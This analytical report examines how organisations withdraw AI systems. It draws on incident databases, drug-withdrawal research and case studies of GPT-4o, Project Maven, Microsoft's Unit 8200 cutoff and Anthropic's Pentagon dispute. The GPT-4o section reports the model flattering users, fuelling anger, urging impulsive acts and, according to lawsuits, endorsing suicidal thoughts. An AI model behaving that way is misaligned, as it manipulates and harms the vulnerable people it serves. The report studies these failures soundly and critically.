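In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for AI systems that organisations had given up. They used the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that records how the developer or user responded, using words such as "suspension", "withdrawal" and "scrapped", and found 143 matches. After reading these, they discarded 52 that didn't involve an AI system or in which the system hadn't ended for good.

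That left 91 cases of abandonment, 77 of them after deployment. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91. A shortage of money, staff or other resources contributed to only four. The counts for the other causes differ between the paper's text and its summary table. For example, the count for conflicts or changing priorities within the organisation is three in the text and ten in the table, so it is unreliable. The differences are too small to matter much for feedback from users and critics (48 in the text and 45 in the table) and for legal concerns (38 and 37).

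The 91 cases make up about 4% of the database, but that figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often organisations give up troubled AI systems. Some entries don't involve an AI system at all, and a volunteer may write an entry during a controversy and never record how it ended. The search would also miss endings described in terms it didn't include.

Chappidi and Singh left out systems that came back or were only partly withdrawn. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to run them in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which makes software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest. The two-week interruption to Fable 5 would also be excluded. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of abandonment, but it removes those in which a suspension or restriction may have been the right choice. Because the 91 cases are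 almost all withdrawals, they are of limited use for deciding between suspension and withdrawal.

To find endings that never became news, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI systems. They had 28 usable responses, which described 12 systems that an organisation had given up. Only one of the 12 had reached deployment, a chatbot that helped people apply for public assistance. The respondents also described five systems that they thought their organisation should have stopped but didn't:

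- a language model that summarised press material about Congress and public policy
- a tool that predicted software bugs from troubleshooting records
- a language model that helped manage security vulnerabilities
- a tool that extracted details of leases from documents
- a system for detecting outbreaks of disease.

The respondent who worked on the lease tool had warned that it might invent details, but the client wanted a solution that used AI. In all five cases the respondent thought the project should have stopped before or during development, so none shows a developer refusing to withdraw a product already in use. The survey also gives only the respondent's side, and a manager might have said that the bug predictor turned out well.

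Respondents gave far more ordinary reasons than those in the database. Ethical concerns were a factor in only 3 of the 17 cases where they had seen a system stopped or wanted it stopped. Poor data, weak performance and other technical problems were the most common reasons, and a lack of resources was much more common than in the public cases. Most respondents also reported no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead. Twenty-eight volunteers can't show how common any of this is, but the contrast with the database is large. Public collections probably exaggerate how often ethical concerns end a project, because a company that drops a product for being expensive and disappointing has no reason to announce it, and nobody has reason to protest.

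The same bias affects the evidence about the press. All three groups of researchers found many of their cases through news reports, so they were bound to find that news reports often came before an ending. The collections also overlap in their sources and cases. Johnson and colleagues also searched the AIAAIC Repository, and their 40 cases share several systems with the 61 of Redden and colleagues, including PredPol in Los Angeles and a Dutch system for detecting benefits fraud. Their agreement that publicity matters is therefore weaker support than three separate studies would provide. The Oregon case is better evidence because, after four quiet years, the decision came two weeks after an investigation.

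### How long medicines take

Medicine has kept records of withdrawals for much longer. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' databases, reference books and journals for medicines withdrawn because of suspected harm to patients. Almost all the withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, they looked up the years of its launch, the first report of the harm, and the first withdrawal in any country.

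| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Medicines launched after 1960 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch to first reported harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported harm to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Delays varied widely around the six-year figure. A quarter of the medicines were withdrawn within about a year of the first report, and another quarter took 15 years or more. The delay was measured to the first withdrawal in any country, so patients elsewhere often waited longer. The collection also leaves out harmful medicines that were still on sale in 2014, whose delays could be even longer.

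Some of the delay was justified. The first report might be a doctor's account of one patient who fell ill after taking a drug, which is a reason to investigate but may not be enough to withdraw an effective treatment from everyone else. The review can't show how much of the delay was avoidable and how much regulators needed to establish the cause.

Harm from newer drugs was first reported sooner after launch, but among drugs launched after 1960, the time from that report to withdrawal didn't fall consistently. Drugs whose harm came to light quickly were not withdrawn any faster afterwards. However, Onakpoya and colleagues note that from 1985 onwards more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole collection.

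Comparisons by launch date are also biased in favor of the newer drugs. A medicine launched in 2005 could enter the collection only if a country withdrew it within about nine years, whereas one launched in 1960 had more than fifty. Some of the difference between six years and three must come from this cut-off.

Earlier detection didn't reliably bring earlier action, which is the more useful finding for AI developers. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of proving that a drug caused the harm, along with inconsistent enforcement, may explain the delays. A company that monitors incidents better but never decides how much evidence is enough to withdraw could face similar delays. Regulators often acted without strong proof. For 71% of the medicines, the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports, though this was true of only 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008.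 Onakpoya and colleagues recommend common guidelines for when to withdraw a drug, faster formal studies once someone suspects harm, and the option of temporary suspensions or restrictions.

Only 43 of the 462 medicines, about 9%, were withdrawn everywhere, while 179, or 39%, were withdrawn in a single country. Some of those 179 may never have been sold anywhere else, since the researchers had no record of where each drug was approved. Withdrawals were less common in Africa than on any other continent, and delays there were usually longer than in Europe or North America. The researchers connect this with weak regulators, citing the World Health Organization's finding that 39% of African countries lacked adequate capacity to regulate medicines.

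Collections even differ in what they count as a withdrawal. Onakpoya and colleagues included medicines withdrawn in only one form, such as an injection, and medicines that later returned to the market. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, which draws on their review, is stricter and counts a medicine as completely withdrawn in a country only if every form of it was withdrawn there. Anyone collecting AI withdrawals would similarly have to decide whether to count a model that a developer removes from its chatbot but leaves available through the API.

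Drug withdrawals are a better comparison for withdrawing an AI system because it is dangerous than because its use is indefensible. Regulators can force a company to take a drug off the market, doctors have an established way to report harm, and a drug doesn't change after approval. AI developers can often repair or roll back a model within days, so a delay of six years would be much harder to excuse. They also have less help noticing harm, particularly when it falls on people who don't know a model was involved.

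### Systems that were right to stay

Even a complete list of past withdrawals isn't enough to work out which warning signs should make a developer withdraw. Suppose 1,000 systems are in use and 50 of them are dangerous. Newspapers criticise 40 of the dangerous systems and 190 of the 950 sound ones. A researcher who studied only the dangerous systems would find that 80% had bad press, and might recommend withdrawing any system that newspapers criticise. But only 40 of the 230 criticised systems are dangerous, so a developer that followed the recommendation would be withdrawing a sound system about five times in six.

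In the medicine review, withdrawn products made up less than 2% of the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1950 and 2011. Nobody can calculate the same figure for AI because nobody knows how many systems are in use. The medicine figure also doesn't show how many of the other drugs deserved to stay on the market, or whether regulators removed some good drugs by mistake.

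The 16 surviving systems in Johnson and colleagues' collection aren't a suitable comparison group, because critics wanted all of them gone and the researchers weren't trying to decide which owners were right. Chappidi and Singh provide a better one, because their respondents also described 23 systems they thought their organisations were right to develop. But the respondents were judging their own organisations' work, so they may have been as biased as the managers in the escalation experiments.

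A fair test would follow a group of deployments from launch, including those that nobody complains about, and record the warnings, decisions and later harm for each. Researchers would first need a list of the systems in use. Redden and colleagues want governments to publish registers of their automated systems, as Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already do.

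## Case reports: products withdrawn, restored or kept by their developers

Collections of past withdrawals show that a product ended and roughly when, but seldom what its developer considered. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, allows a closer look because OpenAI withdrew the model or an update to it three times in ten months. In April 2025, it rolled back an update that had made the model flatter people. In August, it removed the model itself, then restored it for paying subscribers after a protest. In February 2026, it retired the model from ChatGPT and did not bring it back.

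### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. To make such an update, the company trains an existing model further, using reward signals to score its responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether a response is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight given to each affects how the updated model behaves.

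The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

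Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

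The users' approval may even have been weak evidence that the update was sycophantic. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that trial users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the sound ones. A good trial then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 14%. If expert testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones, their unease raises it further, to about 45%. A developer deciding whether to keep a product has the same problem, because ratings, time spent in the product and subscription renewals can all look best when the product's fault is that it pleases people too much.

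OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so many people could have used the faulty version in those few days. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

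OpenAI responded quickly and sensibly, applying a partial fix within hours of recognising the problem without letting it delay the rollback. But the decision was about as easy as such decisions get. The earlier version was ready, nobody had had time to depend on the new one, and the work put into the update couldn't be recovered either way. Withdrawing it meant little more than a day's careful engineering and some embarrassment.

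Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also promised new tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users, and fuller announcements. These changes all concern how the company releases a model, and none specifies what would make it withdraw one that people had been using for a year.

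### Removal and return in August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Users protested, many under the slogan #Keep4o, and the company soon restored the model for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some of the protesters had become attached to a model known for its people-pleasing style.

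OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because of feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers. They said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

These reasons support different decisions. The need for more time is a difficulty of withdrawing that shrinks as people adapt, so it justifies a delay with an end date. A preference for the old model's warmth is a benefit of keeping it, and may not fade. If that preference was a reason to restore the model in August, it could be an equally good reason to keep it every year after that. The same kind of evidence had also misled OpenAI in April, when users liked a version that the company soon judged unacceptable.

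Even so, OpenAI may have been right to restore the model. Adults can reasonably prefer a warm conversational partner to a cool one, and OpenAI restored a different version from the one it had rolled back. But OpenAI couldn't tell from subscribers' enthusiasm whether the model was good for them.

OpenAI was probably more willing to remove the model because it could easily restore it, and users' knowledge of this probably gave them more reason to protest. Complaining would have been pointless if the company had destroyed the model. A reversible withdrawal is safer in that the developer can correct a mistake, but it also gives people a reason to campaign for the product's return.

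### What research on the protest found

Several groups of researchers studied what the protesters wrote. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) looked at comments in Japanese and English after the switch to GPT-5. One Japanese user called the old model a friend of the heart and said they had cried all morning. An English-speaking user compared its removal to losing a companion. Others did not mention attachment and made ordinary product complaints, such as that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

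*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes one user who saw ChatGPT only as a way of reaching "Rui", a character who the user believed couldn't exist without GPT-4o. Others wrote that the model had calmed them when they were depressed or had saved them from anxiety. To them, the change of model felt like having to start again with a stranger, which they had neither expected nor agreed to.

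A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted posts from the movement by theme. Its percentages imply about 57,400 classifiable posts.

| Theme | Posts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How users saw OpenAI's response, and whether they trusted it | 8,787 | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 8,548 | 14.9% |
| Organising the campaign | 6,262 | 10.9% |
| Users' rights and the governance of AI | 5,566 | 9.7% |

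People wrote about OpenAI's conduct as often as about their own experiences with the model. Another theme in the study was how OpenAI handled the change, including how much notice it gave and whether the replacement was ready. This suggests that the way OpenAI withdrew the model caused part of the anger, and a developer can address that without keeping the product.

All this evidence comes from people who chose to post, and mostly from people who had joined a campaign. It shows what the protest was about, but not how many ChatGPT users felt the same way or whether those upset in August were still upset in October.

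Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and rejected it. If that is right, users may have missed a familiar character more than any quality the newer models lacked, in which case improving the next model would not have fully consoled them. However, rating a model's responses could miss something a user had built up with it over months.

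The same paper reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. That makes attachment itself a safety concern. In most products, the fault is separate from whatever makes the product hard to withdraw. The algorithm that cut home care in Arkansas, for example, was hard to remove because the state had no other process, not because of how it harmed people. With a chatbot that flatters and comforts, the trait that may harm some users also makes many of them want to keep it. Withdrawal then gets harder as the danger grows, and a developer may wait a long time for users to lose interest.

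### Attachment and revenue in the calculation

Withdrawing a model can distress users and lose subscriptions, though the lost subscriptions mostly hurt the company. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, which fits a concern for revenue but also the simpler explanation that an extra model is expensive to run and the company wanted to limit its use. OpenAI hasn't published how many people cancelled or threatened to.

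The chemical plant example compared the cost of leaving with the chance of a single large accident. A chatbot is more likely to seriously harm a few people out of many, so the comparison needs a rate of harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500,000 people use an old model, each values it at $200 a year more than its replacement, and switching would cost each of them $100 in lost work and distress. Removing the model then costs them $150 million over the first year. If a suicide or a comparable harm counts as $10 million, removal is better once the old model would cause more than 15 such harms in that year, or about one for every 33,000 users.

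The replacement also causes harm. If the newer model would cause 40% as many such harms among the same people, removing the old one prevents only 60% of them, and the break-even point rises from 15 to 25. This is the replacement effect again, but here the users move to the developer's own next model. OpenAI can estimate the difference much better than it could with a rival's product, because it can run the same tests on both models.

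The people who stay with an old model may also be at higher risk than the average user. After August 2025 only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and those who chose it presumably included many of the users most attached to it. A low rate of harm among all ChatGPT users in the spring of 2025 would therefore be weak evidence about the rate among those still using GPT-4o that autumn. These users may also have benefited more than average, since they were the ones who said the model helped them most.

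Limiting access by age is a narrower measure than withdrawal. By January 2026 OpenAI had introduced a system in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. An age limit could protect many teenagers while adults kept the model, but it would not protect vulnerable adults. One of the lawsuits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT encouraged him.

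### Retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that most had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said that protesters' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust qualities such as warmth. It added that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

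Of the 500 million weekly users of the previous April, 0.1% would be 500,000 people, though the true number could be well above or below that because the 0.1% is a daily share and the total number of users had changed. The share was bound to be small, since most users don't pay and OpenAI had offered GPT-4o only to those who did. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The figure doesn't measure how much each user depends on the product, but it does show that far fewer people would lose something than in August.

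Subscribers had 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in their Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. The extra seven weeks are understandable, because a company may need time to test a replacement. But people who relied on the model for comfort got the shorter notice, even though emotional dependence on it had caused so much trouble in August.

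Anthropic has given more notice when retiring models. In *Model deprecations*, it promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave customers 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn of 2026 and about six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025. The comparison with GPT-4o isn't exact, because these dates apply to developers who use the API, and OpenAI's users had known since August that the company wanted to drop GPT-4o. Anthropic also acknowledges that retirement burdens users who value a particular model. It has committed to preserving old models' weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

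The notice rule on Anthropic's page makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer that wants to withdraw such a model quickly would do better to promise notice "except where continued use is unsafe", and to say who decides whether it is unsafe.

OpenAI also retired a successor, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after it retired GPT-4o. Users who had moved to GPT-5.1 for its improved warmth had to move again. A replacement does much less to ease a withdrawal if users expect to lose it too.

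GPT-4o also remained available through the API when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Other companies could still build products with it, and users with some technical skill could still talk to it. The February decision therefore applied only to ChatGPT. This fits OpenAI's stated reasons, which were about usage. Continued API access would be harder to explain if OpenAI had concluded that the model was unsafe in every setting. ChatGPT does add its own risks, though, such as a memory of past conversations, which OpenAI had found could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

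### The lawsuits

Families were suing OpenAI during the period when it removed and restored GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least in part to his misuse of the product. In November 2025 the company faced four more wrongful death claims.

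In February 2026, the month of the retirement, a California court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be handled together. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The campaign group Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring many of the cases, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o. No court has yet decided whether the model caused the harm.

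Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update, so any part ChatGPT played in his death involved an earlier version. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI fixed a conspicuous fault in April by returning to a model that had a less conspicuous version of the same fault. Hundreds of millions of people could see the flattery and post examples of it within hours, whereas the conversations in the lawsuits were private and in several cases came to light only after somebody had died. Rollback is a good remedy for a problem that began with the latest version, but a developer first needs to check that it did.

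OpenAI's retirement notice for GPT-4o doesn't indicate that the lawsuits influenced the decision. They may not have, since 0.1% daily use is enough to explain retiring almost any model. A company being sued also has reason to keep quiet about safety, because saying publicly that the model was dangerous could hurt its defence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this was a routine retirement, a response to harm, or some of each. Anyone who later includes GPT-4o in a collection of past withdrawals will have to rely on the reason OpenAI gave, and OpenAI had an interest in which reason that was.

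Lawsuits against OpenAI continued after it retired GPT-4o. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The eight complaints mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and build dependency. They also cover the collection of children's data and autonomous agents that commit computer crimes, so they aren't only about GPT-4o. Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Texas has also sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

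The longer a developer keeps a harmful model in use, the more it may owe for future conversations, which is a reason to act. Whatever it already owes for past conversations is no reason to keep the model, just as what was owed to the families whom the Dutch algorithm falsely accused was no reason to keep that algorithm.

The states and OpenAI also disagree about what caused users' attachment to the model. OpenAI describes the April sycophancy as an accident of training, while the states see it as a plan to keep people engaged. Users' distress at losing the model is equally real in either case, and should carry the same weight when the developer decides how to withdraw it. But if a company deliberately makes its product hard to give up, it shouldn't be able to cite that difficulty as a reason against intervention. Otherwise any developer could protect a product from withdrawal by making its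 users more dependent on it.

### What commitment explains

The three decisions involved the same company and the same model, which makes them easier to compare than most cases.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What OpenAI took away | An update | The model | The model |
| How long it had been out | Less than a week | 15 months | 21 months |
| Notice | None | None | 15 days |
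| What users got instead | The previous version | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| What followed | OpenAI completed the rollback in about a day | OpenAI restored the model for subscribers | OpenAI completed the retirement, with a longer period for organisations |

Commitment explains the difference between April and August fairly well. The April update was only four days old, so nobody had built a routine or a friendship around it, whereas by August people had spent more than a year with the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues feared that developers would hesitate in this way to withdraw a model.

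It doesn't explain why the retirement succeeded in February. The people still choosing the model by then were probably more attached to it, on average, than its users had been the previous August. But there were fewer of them, they had some notice, and OpenAI had spent six months adapting the replacement to their complaints. This suggests that a company that plans ahead can make it easier to withdraw even a model whose users are strongly attached to it. The growing number of lawsuits may also have made the company more determined, and three decisions are too few to separate these causes.

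OpenAI also had different reasons for the two withdrawals. In April, it had decided that the update was bad for people. In August, as far as its own account shows, it was replacing an old product with a new one, so giving way to the protest meant only some extra computing power and slight embarrassment. A developer readily reverses a withdrawal that it considers optional. OpenAI's conduct in 2025 doesn't show whether it would have resisted the same protest if it had thought GPT-4o was dangerous.

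## Case reports: military and intelligence customers

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each faced a dispute over what a military or intelligence customer was doing, or might do, with their technology. Google let a contract expire, Microsoft switched off some of a customer's services, and Anthropic refused new terms, after which the customer left.

### Google and Project Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, which it was collecting faster than its analysts could watch. Google joined as a subcontractor that September, and its software picked out objects such as vehicles for analysts to review. Google didn't announce the work. In internal emails that later reached the press, a senior scientist warned colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when discussing the contract publicly.

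Gizmodo revealed Google's role on 6 March 2018. Within a month, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June, about twelve weeks after the Gizmodo report, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't seek another contract. Google stayed for nine more months, until the existing contract ended in March 2019.

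Google told its staff that the Project Maven contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails put it at $15 million or more, with expected growth to as much as $250 million. Even the largest figure was small for Google, so the main loss from withdrawing was the military business that might have followed.

Google defended its work on Maven, saying that humans reviewed every flagged image and that the software was for non-offensive uses. Critics replied that the same analysis could help choose whom to kill. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defense secretary, objected that the critics were ignoring the lives it might save. Nobody had evidence at the time of which effect would be larger.

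Maven carried on without Google. By the end of 2019, the press had reported that Palantir, a data analysis company, had taken over much of the work and that Anduril, a weapons company, had joined. In 2024, an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That year the Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of the project, and later raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. In the replacement calculation, rivals eventually took over nearly all of the use. At most, Google's exit prevented the work the programme couldn't do while it looked for substitutes, and no public evidence shows how much that was.

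The exit changed Google more than it changed Maven, at least for a while. Six days after the announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and all work on weapons, though Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

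But by December 2022 Google had a share in the successor to that contract. In February 2025 it removed the list of uses it would not pursue, ending a ban on weapons work that had lasted less than seven years. Two executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in developing AI. Google had written the ban under pressure from its employees, and that pressure had weakened. In 2024 the company fired about 50 people after protests against a contract with Israel. In December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

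### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Early in 2025, the Guardian and the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza, and some Microsoft employees protested. In May, the company said that internal and external reviewers had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

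On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022. By July the Israeli military held about 11,500 terabytes of data there, mostly on servers in the Netherlands. Sources from the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Some also said the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

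Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review with an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled specific storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry to enforce its existing terms, which Smith said didn't allow mass surveillance of civilians.

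The second review relied on Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages rather than the customer's files, and much of that material would presumably have been available in May. The first review had examined whether the technology had been used to hurt people, which Microsoft was badly placed to know, while the second examined what the customer was buying and where it was storing its data. The Guardian also reported that executives feared some employees in Israel hadn't disclosed everything they knew during the first review. If so, Microsoft had depended on the staff closest to the customer, the same weakness that the escalation experiments found in managers who already believe in a product.

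The shutdown came seven weeks after the August report, but about eight months after the first press reports and almost four years after the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss moving sensitive material to Azure. Microsoft said that Nadella hadn't known what the unit planned to store. The unit's own spending isn't public, but the Associated Press reported that the ministry as a whole signed a three-year contract worth $133 million in 2021.

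Most of that relationship continued. Smith said the decision didn't affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and other parts of the ministry kept their services. The unit also appears to have kept its recordings. According to unnamed intelligence sources cited by the Guardian, it moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put it in Amazon's cloud. The Guardian's account doesn't establish that the data reached Amazon. An Israeli security official said losing Microsoft's services had not damaged the military's capabilities.

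Notice, which protects people who depend on a chatbot, probably protected the use that Microsoft wanted to stop in this case. The customer knew from the press that a cut-off was possible and had seven weeks to prepare. Microsoft could have frozen the account on 6 August, but it would have been acting on a newspaper report it hadn't checked and risking disruption to work unrelated to the recordings. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's engineers had helped the unit build its secure area. Under UN Guiding Principle 19, that kind of help could count as contributing to the harm, which would have been a reason to act sooner.

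### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company had loosened its usage rules for the military, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

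In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei said that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The weapons objection concerns a dangerous system. A better model would worsen the surveillance problem, which is mainly that the use is indefensible.

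Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account that the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits.

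Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months to phase it out where necessary. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

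The government ended the deployment. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, but it never withdrew Claude, and the two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, wrote that they were "very close". It is less clear whether the department also cancelled its contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that it did, but the government argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

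Lin found that once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and couldn't check whether the department respected them. The limits were also narrow. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use wouldn't have broken either limit.

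### The government's argument

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin summarised the department's basic position as being that the department, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain an army, but none of them chose Amodei. A supplier's limits might also cause trouble during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic meant this as flexibility, but Michael treated it as a claim to approve military decisions.

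Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that the existing contract clearly allowed. Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it. But an officer planning the next operation might reasonably have wondered whether someone at Anthropic would try to stop that one.

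NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. The department could still have had a reason to oppose the limits, even if they would have had little effect on its plans. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are imprecise terms, and a government with no plans for either use might still not want a supplier to decide what they mean.

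The government's other argument was that it couldn't trust the product. A developer trains its model to refuse some tasks, and the customer can't fully inspect the result. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government later dropped the claim that the company could interfere with a deployed model. The government still maintained that a future version could arrive with hidden limits. Two of the appeal judges found this persuasive at the hearing in May. One called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

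Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of something essential reserves control over lawful military uses. On this view, Anthropic would have been entitled to withdraw completely but not to stay on its own conditions.

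This is a good reason for an army to prefer a different supplier, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose one, but it is a weaker reason for the penalties. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. It also had trouble explaining why it had threatened to force the company to supply the military and called it a danger to the military in the same week. By April the government was discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it.

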